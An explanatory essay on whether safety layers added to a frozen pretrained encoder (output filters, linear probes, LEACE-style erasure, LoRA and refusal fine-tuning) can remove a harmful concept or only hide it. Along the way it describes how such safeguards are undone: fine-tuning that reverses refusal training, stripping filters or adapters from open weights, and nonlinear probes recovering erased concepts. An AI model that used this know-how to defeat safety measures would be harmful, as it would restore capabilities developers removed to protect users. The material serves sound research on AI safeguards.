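# Can safety be added on top of a frozen model that already encodes a harmful concept?

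## Encoders, frozen weights and the safety layers added on top

Many AI systems that handle text or images are built on one large neural network, which a developer trained on an enormous collection of data, in a stage called pretraining, before anyone had settled exactly what to use it for. The data come largely from the web and include material that nobody wants a finished product to reproduce, such as pornography or technical detail about weapons. Developers mostly deal with this after pretraining, for example by filtering the output or training the network a little further so that it refuses certain requests. They could instead remove the unwanted material from the data, but a developer who thinks of that too late has to pretrain again. How much the later additions can achieve is disputed, because a network that has already learned a harmful concept may still contain it after they are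 made.

### What an encoder produces

An encoder is a pretrained network, or part of one, that turns an input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the input's representation. The vector's length depends on the encoder's design. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists 768 numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the prompt. A language model with seven billion weights may use several thousand. The content is in the pattern of numbers, and a single number need not mean anything by itself. Inputs with similar content tend to get vectors that are close together.

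The parts of a system that come after the encoder often receive only its representation of the input. If an encoder gave identical vectors for "a glass of wine" and "a glass of water", those parts could not tell which one the user had typed. When the vectors differ consistently between inputs that involve a concept and inputs that don't, a later part can learn to detect the difference and may use it to block the concept or to draw it.

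### Why developers freeze encoders

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Freezing an encoder means leaving its weights unchanged while training other parts of the system.

The usual reason for freezing a text encoder is to save memory and computing time. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, froze the text encoder of Imagen, Google's image generator. When the weights are fixed, a developer can compute the representation of every caption once, before training the image model, so the encoder adds almost no memory use or computing time during training.

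The other reason for freezing an encoder is reuse. Meta's image encoder DINOv3 has seven billion weights. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, designed it to work well while frozen, so that one pass through the network can serve several tasks. The parts that others train on top can be tiny. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a frozen DINOv3 with a small classifier that reads chest X-rays from the encoder's 4,096-number output. The classifier had about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03 per cent of the encoder's size. Every product built on the same frozen encoder starts from the same representation, including whatever concepts it encodes.

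An encoder can be partly frozen. *DINO-FIL* (2026), which is about finding the parts of a photograph that an AI has painted in, compares versions of a DINOv3 encoder with 0, 6, 12, 16, 24 and all 32 layers unfrozen.

### An image generator with a frozen text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.x is a family of text-to-image models from 2022. Much of the research on removing concepts from image generators has used it or similar models. Its three networks are a text encoder with about 123 million weights, an autoencoder with 84 million and a denoising network, or U-Net, with 860 million, according to the forum post *Stable Diffusion Parameter Budget Allocation*.

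Stable Diffusion first passes a prompt to its text encoder, which returns one vector per token. The encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and Stable Diffusion's developers used it unchanged. The university notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, which assembles the generator from its parts, downloads the encoder directly from OpenAI's release.

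The U-Net then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps. At every step it uses the token vectors through cross-attention, which gives each region of the emerging image its own weighted mix of them. The U-Net works on a compressed version of the image, not on pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, the autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold and keeps four numbers per position. This reduces a full-colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. When the U-Net has finished, the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into a picture.

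Only the U-Net learned anything new during Stable Diffusion's own training. The developers took a compressed image, added noise ε to it to get z_t (with t marking how much noise), and trained the U-Net to predict that noise from z_t and the caption y. The quantity to minimise was the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε_θ is the U-Net and τ the text encoder. In the design that Stable Diffusion grew out of, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, adjusted ε_θ and τ together. Stable Diffusion keeps τ fixed, following Imagen. A concept can therefore sit in two places, in the text encoder, which learned it from OpenAI's data, and in the U-Net, which learned to turn the encoder's vectors into pictures.

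The U-Net was trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of web images that includes adult material, and CompVis calls the model "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The model ships with a safety checker that runs at the very end. natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, written for a later version's model card, explains that the checker compares each finished image with a hidden list of unwanted concepts. The checker doesn't change the text encoder or the U-Net, and it can flag an image only after the network has made it.

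Later generators use other denoising networks, and some are not diffusion models, but they still depend on text encoders. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity, one or more text encoders produce vectors and a narrow layer passes them to the network that makes the image.

### A language model with refusal training and a classifier

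A chatbot's network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones, called activations or hidden states. The network has no separate encoder, but the layers up to some chosen depth can serve as one, and the activations at that depth are the representation.

Developers add safety measures at two points. After pretraining, they train the model further on examples in which the right reply to a harmful request is a refusal. This changes weights throughout the network, but it is not enough on its own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they added a monitor to Google's Gemini models because current refusal training is weak against attack.

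That monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one concept from a representation. The model whose activations it reads stays frozen while the probe trains. In the simplest version, the probe takes the activation vector x of a token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w·x + b)

If s exceeds a threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing the answer. The probe adds very little computation, since the model has to compute x anyway. The simplest probe tested in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has 3,584 weights on one seven-billion-weight model, one for each number in the vector. But a probe depends entirely on the encoder, so each new model needs a newly trained probe.

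Companies run such probes on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. A flag at the first stage only triggers a closer look, so many false alarms are acceptable there.

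### Reading, transforming and retraining

The safety checker, the refusal training and the probe are all downstream layers in the broad sense that they are added after pretraining. They differ in what they do to the representation z = E(x), where E is the encoder and x is an input.

A filter computes a score from z, or from something produced from z, and uses that score to allow or block the output. It doesn't change z or the weights of E. Probes are filters, and so is the safety checker, which scores the finished image.

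An erasure layer replaces the encoder's output z with a new vector r(z), built so that the unwanted concept no longer appears in it, and passes r(z) to the rest of the system. The encoder still produces z. Some methods for image generators work similarly at a later stage. For instance, Safe Latent Diffusion, as described in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, pushes the image away from unwanted content during the denoising steps, with no extra training.

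The remaining option is to change weights, by training further on new examples. This is fine-tuning, and it comes in lighter and heavier forms. An adapter is a small trainable part that the developer inserts into a network whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *DinoDental* (2026), a study of dental images, sets it beside the alternatives: with LoRA the encoder's own weights do not move, and training adjusts only low-rank additions to its layers. "Low-rank" means that the correction to a large table of weights W is the product of two thin tables,

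W′ = W + BA

so that there is far less to learn. For a table of 768 by 768, W has 589,824 entries; with B and A each eight numbers wide, the correction has 12,288, about 2 per cent as many. The original W is still there, and whoever subtracts BA gets the old network back.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, so strictly speaking it is not a method for frozen models. This section covers it because, like a filter or an erasure layer, it is applied after the network has learned the concept. Refusal training is usually done this way, and so is most unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or a capability.

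Kumar and colleagues sort safety methods for image generators by whether they alter the model or leave it frozen and work from outside, since anyone who holds the weights can detach an outside part. Their own method replaces the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network, so there is no separate module to remove. This makes the safety change harder to undo for someone who has only the modified model. It matters less when the developer has already published the original, because anyone can then put the old layer back.

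### Who can reach the weights

How well any of these measures holds depends on what someone trying to bypass it can access. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) carefully distinguishes the kinds of access.

Most users can only send prompts. The company runs the model and its filters on its own computers, and the user sees only the final answer or a refusal. Some customers can also use hosted fine-tuning, in which the company trains a copy of the model on the customer's examples and lets the customer use the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. These customers can change the weights without seeing them, within the methods and checks the company allows. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter, read the representation before an erasure layer changes it, remove an adapter, or train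 the whole network further.

Freezing an encoder offers no protection at this last level. It is a choice one developer made during one round of training, and nothing in the file enforces it. People unfreeze encoders for ordinary reasons. DiffEngine's *Stable Diffusion Training*, the manual of an open-source toolkit, covers versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that retrain the text encoder, which the model's original developers had kept frozen. *Foreseeing the Invisible*, a 2026 project to reconstruct damaged leaf fossils, got only generic rounded outlines from a frozen DINOv3, but full fine-tuning recovered the margins of individual leaves within a few passes over the data.

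Creţu and colleagues put the difference between access levels into a formula. Suppose an attacker spends time t₁ modifying the model and time t₂ on each image made and checked, and needs Q attempts to succeed with some chosen probability. A defence is good enough against that attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is a period long enough to count as safe; their example is twenty years. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, then n attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A success rate of one in a hundred sounds low, but it gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within 299 attempts, which is not many for a machine that makes an image in seconds.

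For someone with only prompts, t₁ is zero, so the defence has to make Q enormous. A large Q does little against someone with the weights if a short round of training brings it down again, so the defence must also make t₁ large, ideally comparable to training from scratch. Current practice is far from that. CompVis reports 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for Stable Diffusion v1, about 17 years on a single chip, whereas Creţu and colleagues put a typical LoRA fine-tuning run at under an hour on a small chip. These figures don't settle the matter, because how much an hour of training can bring back may depend on what the network still contains.

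The question is whether anything added after pretraining can remove a harmful concept that the encoder already represents, or can only block users' access to it. For users who can only send prompts, a concept that no prompt can elicit is effectively gone, even if the weights still fully encode it. With hosted fine-tuning, the company keeps its filters in place, but a customer's training may undo refusal training or unlearning. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave out the filters, so safety depends on how much of the concept survives in the network and how much work it takes to recover it.

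## What it means to encode a concept, and what would count as removing it

To measure how much of a concept survives in a network, researchers must first define what it means for the network to encode that concept. They can check whether a procedure can predict, from the network's representation of an input, whether the input involved the concept.

### Readable by whom

Whether a model encodes a concept depends on who is trying to read it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, and someone with unlimited computing time could decrypt it, but to everyone else it looks like noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that a measure of information should depend on what the reader can compute.

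Their definition works as follows. Let z be the representation and let c be the label, 1 if the input involves the concept and 0 if not. Let V be a class of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader f in V looks at z and gives a probability to each value of c. The usual penalty for a guess is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true label. Write H_V(c | z) for the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can reach, and H_V(c) for the lowest it can reach while ignoring z, that is, with the best constant guess. The usable information is the difference:

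I_V(z → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | z)

An encoder encodes a concept for the readers in V when this number is above zero. Pont and Garth (2026) score concepts similarly in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, by how much a fitted probe improves on the best constant prediction.

If V contains every possible reader, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and the definition stops being helpful. When an encoder gives different inputs different vectors, an unlimited reader can recover any property of the input from its vector, but it could do the same from the raw pixels. Saying that an encoder "has" a concept is interesting only when the reader is limited, and preferably when the same reader does worse on the raw input.

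A small example shows how much the choice of reader matters. Suppose that a representation has two numbers, x and y, each of which is 1 or −1, and that all four combinations are equally common. The label is the sign of x times y, so the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe computes

s = w₁x + w₂y + b

At the two points where the concept is present, the weights cancel and the average score is b. They also cancel at the two points where it is absent, and the average is b again. Under the logarithmic penalty, scores that spread out around the same average in both groups can only do worse than a constant, so training pushes both weights to zero. The probe ends up giving every point a probability of one half, and the usable information for linear readers is zero. (This is a statement about the penalty. A line drawn by hand can still get three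 of the four points right, by calling only (1, 1) positive.)

Now let the probe have two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, −x − y), s = h₁ + h₂ − 1

When the concept is present, one unit outputs 2 and the other outputs 0, so s = 1. When it is absent, both output 0, so s = −1. This probe is always right. The vectors are the same as before, but for probes of this kind they contain one full bit about the concept, which is all the information there is about it.

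The property that the linear probe ran into is called guardedness: no reader in the stated class predicts the concept better than a constant guess. For linear readers there is an exact condition, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give as

E[z | c = 1] = E[z | c = 0]

To guard a concept against linear probes, the average vector must be the same with and without the concept. In the four-point example, both averages are (0, 0). But in a real system the encoder usually feeds a large nonlinear network, which can easily compute something like x times y in its first few layers. So guardedness against linear probes does not show that an image generator's U-Net will fail to detect the concept.

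### What a probe's accuracy can establish

Researchers estimate usable information by training a probe on labelled examples and testing it on new ones. One advantage of limiting the reader is that usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that for many classes of reader, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

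A high probe score still needs a baseline for comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual controls. One is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights, since even random features carry a good deal of information about the input. Another is to shuffle the labels and see how well the probe can memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear probes, which can score well by memorising.

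Researchers disagree about whether this makes simple probes better. Some prefer them because their success is more likely to reflect the encoder than the probe. Others want the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. For safety, the choice should probably depend on the claim. Monitoring a model requires only one probe that works and takes little compute, but a developer who says that a concept is gone should have tried strong probes of several kinds, because a weak probe can miss a concept that is still encoded.

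### Present, used and drawn out

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the concept is present in the representation. Two separate questions are whether the model uses the concept, so that changing that part of the representation would change its output, and whether anyone can find an input that makes the model produce the concept.

A network can encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still predict tense from the resulting vectors with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for encoders trained on sentences in varied tenses. Much of the information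 seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with, because probes on encoders that started with random word vectors reached only 60 to 63 per cent.

A probe may also rely on features other than the concept it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions that should favour the probe. Their proof assumes that the concept has its own coordinates in the representation and that those coordinates alone allow perfect accuracy. The probe is linear and separates the two classes by the widest possible margin.

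Suppose p is a concept feature and m is an unrelated task feature. The concept is present at (p, m) = (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and absent at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). A probe that uses only p is always right, and the nearest points are 1 away from its boundary. If the probe also gives m half as much weight as p, it is still always right, and that distance grows to about 1.12. Training that favors a larger distance therefore selects the probe that includes m. If p stands for gender and m for profession, this probe uses both, but its accuracy doesn't show this.

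The mixing matters for removal because several methods find a probe's direction and delete it. Kumar and colleagues applied one such method to a classifier that did not use the concept, so deleting the concept should have changed nothing. But on their synthetic data, repeated deletions reduced the classifier's accuracy on its own task to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Someone who saw the drop could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the classifier had relied on the concept.

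Intervening on the model is still the right way to test whether it uses a concept, as long as the intervention is precise. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into about 16,000 features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few recurring directions. They then ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer of True or False responded to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per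 cent.

That evidence comes from one probe on one model, but Kumar and Prasad (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, reach a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models. Their probes could decode nearly every concept they tried, and a probe result alone overstates how many of those concepts the model uses. A concept the model doesn't use is still a safety concern, because anyone who trains new layers on the same representation can use it.

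A model can also represent much more than people can get it to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled a thousand answers to each. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers in two ways, using either the model's output probabilities or a linear classifier that read its hidden states. Measured knowledge was on average 40 per cent higher with the classifier, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in any of its thousand attempts.

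So a model can still encode a concept that is absent from many of its outputs. But the classifier could only rank answers that someone had given it, so a person who didn't know the answer and couldn't list the candidates would not have learned it this way.

### Concepts that nobody trained for

The clearest early evidence that encoders learn more than their developers intend came from small networks. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify photographs of faces by gender, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's last hidden layer. The second classifier was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for always naming the most common group. Accuracy on faces of four races was still 61 to 62 per cent when the gender network had trained on faces of only one race. With another set of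 photographs, showing 500 people, a classifier could identify the person from a gender network's representation 34 per cent of the time, against about 1.4 per cent by guessing.

They compared these numbers with guessing, not with an untrained network, so some of the 62 per cent may be what any network would pass along from the picture. Another test partly addresses this problem. They fine-tuned the gender network to recognise race on a set of faces 2 per cent the size of the original training data, and it beat a network trained from scratch on the same faces by almost five percentage points. Training for gender had apparently produced features that are useful for race too. Song and Shmatikov suspect that this is unavoidable for some tasks, because any set of features that is good for one task may also be useful for another.

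They also tried to prevent it by penalising the network during training for revealing the attribute. With one kind of penalty, accuracy on race fell from 62 to 53 per cent, but it rose to 59 when they trained another network to make the censored vectors more like uncensored ones. Another penalty worked very well on photographs of places, where the network's task was to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. It cut a classifier's accuracy at naming the exact type of scene from 31 to 2.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by less than two points. The results are therefore more mixed than the claim in the paper's summary that censoring cannot suppress such information. They also concern changes made while the network was learning, so they are as relevant to safety during training as to layers added later.

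In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested a fix applied after training. It was designed for word embeddings, an early and very simple kind of frozen encoder that assigns one fixed vector to each word. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender stereotypes from these embeddings. They found a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and set the component along it to zero for every word that should be neutral. They measured bias by the size of that component, so by their measure the bias disappeared.

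Gonen and Goldberg took the thousand words that had been most strongly gendered before the fix and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters based only on how close their altered vectors were to each other. The clusters matched the words' former gender with 92.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained a nonlinear classifier on a thousand words to predict former gender and tested it on four thousand others. It was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent on the original vectors.

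The bias survives because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "teacher", so one can still infer the gender association from its neighbours. Bolukbasi's group had removed the bias as they measured it, but most of it remained. A rival method, which changed how the vectors were trained, did worse on the classifier test, at 97 per cent. Later methods such as LEACE go further than deleting one direction by making the averages of the two groups exactly equal.

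### Two hard cases for the definition

Some harmful concepts are combinations of harmless ones. An image generator may have good reason to represent both named people and nudity, while a nude picture of a real person is something its developer wants to rule out. Let a be 1 if a prompt names a real person and −1 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for nudity. Then

a + b − 1

is positive only when both are present. If linear probes can read each part perfectly, a linear probe can also read the combination, even if the encoder's training data never put the two together. By the definition above, the encoder therefore encodes the combination.

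This seems right for detecting the combination, since someone with the encoder could build a detector for such prompts without teaching the encoder anything new. It is weaker evidence about whether the image generator can produce the combination. The generator may never have learned to put the two parts together, or it may succeed on the first attempt, and the only way to find out is to test its outputs. The example does show that no layer can hide the combination from every detector while leaving both parts fully readable. Developers who filter images of children out of a generator's training data rely on a similar idea, that the generator cannot produce the combination if it hasn't learned one of the parts.

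The other case is a model that can recognise a topic but has learned nothing about it. Similarly, someone who has never studied medicine can usually tell a medical article from a legal one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering medical text out of the training data left language models near chance on medical exams, yet a linear probe could still pick out medical words from the models' activations. This leaves open whether such models encode medicine.

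We can apply the definition only after specifying a label, because a representation can be informative about whether a text concerns medicine but useless for judging whether a treatment is right. When the test is about facts, a probe could memorise the answers if it trained on the same facts, so Gekhman and colleagues require that the test facts be left out of its training. If the probe then ranks the right answers highest, the knowledge must have come from the model, because the question doesn't contain it.

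Discussions of dangerous concepts often conflate recognising a topic with holding harmful knowledge about it. An encoder that recognises questions about nerve agents is useful to a developer who wants to refuse them, but one that holds the synthesis steps is a hazard.

### Five degrees of removal

People who announce that they have removed a concept may mean any of five things.

| Degree of removal | What it claims | How to measure it |
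|---|---|---|
| Absent from outputs | No prompt within some budget of effort makes the system produce the concept | Try many prompts, including hostile ones, and count successes per attempt |
| Unreadable to a class of probes | No reader in the class beats the best constant guess | Train probes from that class on labelled vectors and test them on new ones |
| Statistically independent | The vectors have the same distribution with and without the concept | No general test exists; prove it from the way the vectors are built, or look for violations with ever stronger probes |
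| Expensive to relearn | Bringing the concept back costs about as much as teaching it to a new model | Fine-tune on relevant data and record the examples or computing time needed to match the original |
| Indistinguishable from a model whose training data never included the concept | No test tells the two models apart | Train comparison models without the data and run all the other tests on both |

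Absence from outputs is the easiest form of removal to observe and to overstate. If a thousand independent attempts to elicit the concept all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate for such attempts is below about 0.3 per cent. That bound does not cover a better prompt that nobody tried.

A concept that one class of probes cannot read may still be readable by another. Xu and colleagues tested features that earlier methods had trained to hide attributes such as race or gender from one family of neural networks. Networks from that family mostly failed to recover the attributes, but networks from other families succeeded. The test data also matter. As He and colleagues point out, an erasure method may guarantee that a linear probe performs at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so testing one on those data provides no evidence that the concept was removed.

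Whether erasure conceals a concept also depends on what else the person reading the vectors knows. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, but wants to conceal which patients have had a chest tube. Patients with the diagnosis are much more likely to have a tube. After erasure, the average vectors for patients with and without a tube were equal across the whole set used to fit the eraser. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the vectors still revealed who had a tube.

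If a vector is statistically independent of a concept, no reader of any class can recover the concept from it, including readers that nobody has built yet. Song and Shmatikov call independence "intractable to measure in practice", which is why methods that aim for it settle for something weaker. Independence is also a property of a particular vector, so an erasure layer's output r(z) may be independent of the concept while z still reveals it to anyone who can run the encoder alone. Nor does independence ensure that the concept is absent from outputs. The later network's behavior cannot depend on whether the prompt involved the concept, but a generator could still draw nudity in one picture out of fifty, whatever the prompt. A filter that reads an independent vector cannot detect the concept either.

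To measure how hard a concept is to relearn, Rathi and Radford fine-tune a model on medical text until it predicts such text as well as a model trained on everything. Needing a lot of fine-tuning implies that the concept was absent from the model's outputs, at least for the prompts that testers tried, because if a prompt were enough to bring the concept back, there would be nothing to relearn. It doesn't imply that the concept was unreadable in the model, because a model can recognise a topic and still need a lot of training to learn its facts.

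Indistinguishability is the most important standard for comparing downstream safety with filtering the data. If an unlearning method met it, filtering the data beforehand would have achieved nothing more. Testing this requires pretraining several models on the filtered data, since two runs on the same data give different weights. Downstream methods are meant to avoid that pretraining, and it is affordable only for small models.

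This last standard guarantees only that nothing is left over from the material in question, and meeting it does not imply meeting the others. Race was still readable in Song and Shmatikov's gender networks, even though they had trained on faces of only one race. The same was true of medical concepts in the models trained without medical text. The standard also doesn't guarantee that relearning is slow, because a model that already encodes biology well might learn medicine quickly from a little data.

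### The argument against downstream safety

Rathi and Radford argue that once a base model has a capability it is extremely hard to take out, and that developers should therefore shape what a model learns during pretraining. They list the alternatives and a weakness of each. Users can get around refusal training with clever prompts, a few steps of fine-tuning undo current unlearning methods, and people find cheap ways past the classifiers that companies run on their own servers. For a system built on a frozen encoder, the argument goes like this:

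1. The encoder encodes the harmful concept.
2. Layers added on top leave it there.
3. Whoever reaches the encoder can recover the concept cheaply.
4. A safeguard that an attacker can cheaply undo does not make the system safe.

Therefore safety must come before or during pretraining.

The claim that the encoder encodes the concept needs a label, a class of probes to predict that label, and an untrained encoder for comparison. The claim would be false if strong probes did no better on the pretrained encoder than on one with random weights. If the concept is a combination of harmless parts, the claim would also be false if the encoder lacked any one of them. The label has to stay the same throughout the argument, because evidence that the encoder recognises a topic does not support a later claim that attackers can recover the facts.

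Whether added layers leave the concept in place depends on the kind of layer. Filters do so by definition, since they only read from the model. With an erasure layer, the concept remains in z but may be absent from r(z). Whether fine-tuning leaves the concept in place is an empirical question. Rathi and Radford think it does, because models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to cut out one capability. A single unlearned model would refute this as a general rule if it matched models trained without the relevant data, both under probes at every layer and in the amount of training needed to relearn the concept.

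The premise that the concept is easy to recover should be judged against the effort of teaching the same concept to a model that never had it. If recovery takes nearly as much effort, the attacker gains little from the encoder, and the premise is false. To support the premise, a recovery test also has to bring back whatever makes the concept dangerous, which may be a picture or a working set of instructions. Training a probe takes very little computing, but a probe that detects discussions of nerve agents won't tell anyone how to make one. The premise doesn't cover people who can only send prompts, since they have no direct access to the encoder.

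The last premise is about what safety requires, and experiments alone cannot settle it. It is most plausible when the weights are public, some of the people who download them are determined to undo the safeguard, and one success does serious damage. It is much less plausible when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, or when the worry is that ordinary users will come across harmful material by accident, since they are not trying to undo the safeguard. Someone could also reject the premise by arguing that a safeguard that stops most people is worth having.

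Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth. The four premises imply that downstream layers fail against certain attackers, but not that acting earlier would succeed. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune a model whose developers filtered its data, and if that takes little effort, the model is unsafe too by the standard of the fourth premise. The case for acting during pretraining therefore depends on whether teaching a concept to a model that never had it takes more effort than restoring the concept after the best available removal.

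## Erasing a concept from the encoder's output

An erasure layer passes on a changed vector r(z) in place of the encoder's output z. How far it can hide a concept depends on a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. If c is the concept label and the layer computes r(z) from z alone, then

I(c; r(z)) ≤ I(c; z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about the concept. A layer can only preserve or lose this information.

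This gives erasure one advantage over a filter. If r(z) is independent of the concept, no amount of later training can recover the concept from r(z), though the encoder's own output z is as informative as before. A reversible layer, such as one that rotates z, erases nothing because its effect can be undone. To erase anything, the layer has to map different vectors to the same vector or add noise.

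The inequality can fail for readers with limited computing power. In the earlier example, where the concept was the sign of x times y, a linear probe could not read the concept from the pair (x, y), but it can do so perfectly after a layer computes x times y. A concept that one layer hides from linear probes may therefore become readable to them again a few layers later, although no information has been added.

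### Making the averages equal

The best understood erasure layer is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove that a representation guards a concept against linear probes exactly when every number in it has zero covariance with the concept label. This is the equal-averages condition in another form. For a label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the covariance with the i-th number in z works out as

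Cov(zᵢ, c) = p(1 − p) (E[zᵢ | c = 1] − E[zᵢ | c = 0])

which is zero when the two averages agree and at no other time.

Under the usual penalties, which are convex, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess if the inputs with and without the concept have the same average vector. A linear probe's average score over a group depends only on the group's average vector, so the probe has the same average score on both groups. Because the penalty is convex, giving every input that average score yields an expected penalty no higher than the probe's. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some linear probe beats the best constant guess under the logarithmic penalty, because starting from that guess and shifting the weights slightly along the covariance vector lowers the penalty.

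Now let the erasure layer be affine, meaning that it multiplies z by a fixed matrix A and adds a fixed vector. Write d for the vector of covariances between z and c. The covariance of the output with the concept is Ad, so the layer guards the concept if and only if A sends d to zero. Many matrices do that, including the zero matrix, which erases everything else as well. LEACE is the choice that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between z and r(z):

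r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of z over the data. W is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of z. It transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto Wd, the direction of the concept's covariance with z after whitening. W⁺ reverses the whitening. The layer computes the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the concept, converts it back to the original units and subtracts it from z.

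When the concept is either present or absent, the formula moves each vector along d by an amount proportional to the best linear prediction of the concept. In this case, LEACE removes a single direction, out of 768 for a typical small encoder.

### Four vectors, worked through

Suppose a representation has two numbers and takes four equally common values. The concept is present at (5, −2) and (−1, 10), and absent at (−1, −2) and (−3, −6). The average is (2, 4) with the concept and (−2, −4) without it, so μ is (0, 0) and

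d = ¼ × ((2, 4) − (−2, −4)) = (1, 2)

The first coordinate has variance 9 and the second 36, and the two are uncorrelated, so W divides the first number by 3 and the second by 6. After whitening, d becomes (1/3, 1/3), which lies on the diagonal. Projecting onto the diagonal replaces both numbers with their average.

| z | Concept | Whitened | Part removed, in original units | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
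| (5, −2) | present | (5/3, −1/3) | (2, 4) | (3, −6) |
| (−1, 10) | present | (−1/3, 5/3) | (2, 4) | (−3, 6) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1/3, −1/3) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (−3, −6) | absent | (−1, −1) | (−3, −6) | (0, 0) |

Both groups now average (0, 0), so no linear probe beats a constant guess. A simpler method would delete the component of z along (1, 2) without whitening first. That also equalises the averages, but it moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 30.6, compared with 22.5 for LEACE.

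The last column also shows that the concept is still detectable after LEACE. It is present whenever r(z) differs from (0, 0). A network with two hidden units can detect it without error by checking whether the absolute value of the first number exceeds 1. The vectors with and without the concept have the same average, but only those with it are spread out.

Real encoders behave similarly. He et al. applied LEACE to four image encoders' vectors for photos of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored classifiers by the chance that a random photo with the attribute ranks above a random photo without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the photos used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photos, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.86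 to 0.90.

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE after every layer of a language model to keep a concept out of its later layers. This changes the computation throughout the network, whereas adding a single layer on top of the encoder leaves the encoder's computation unchanged.

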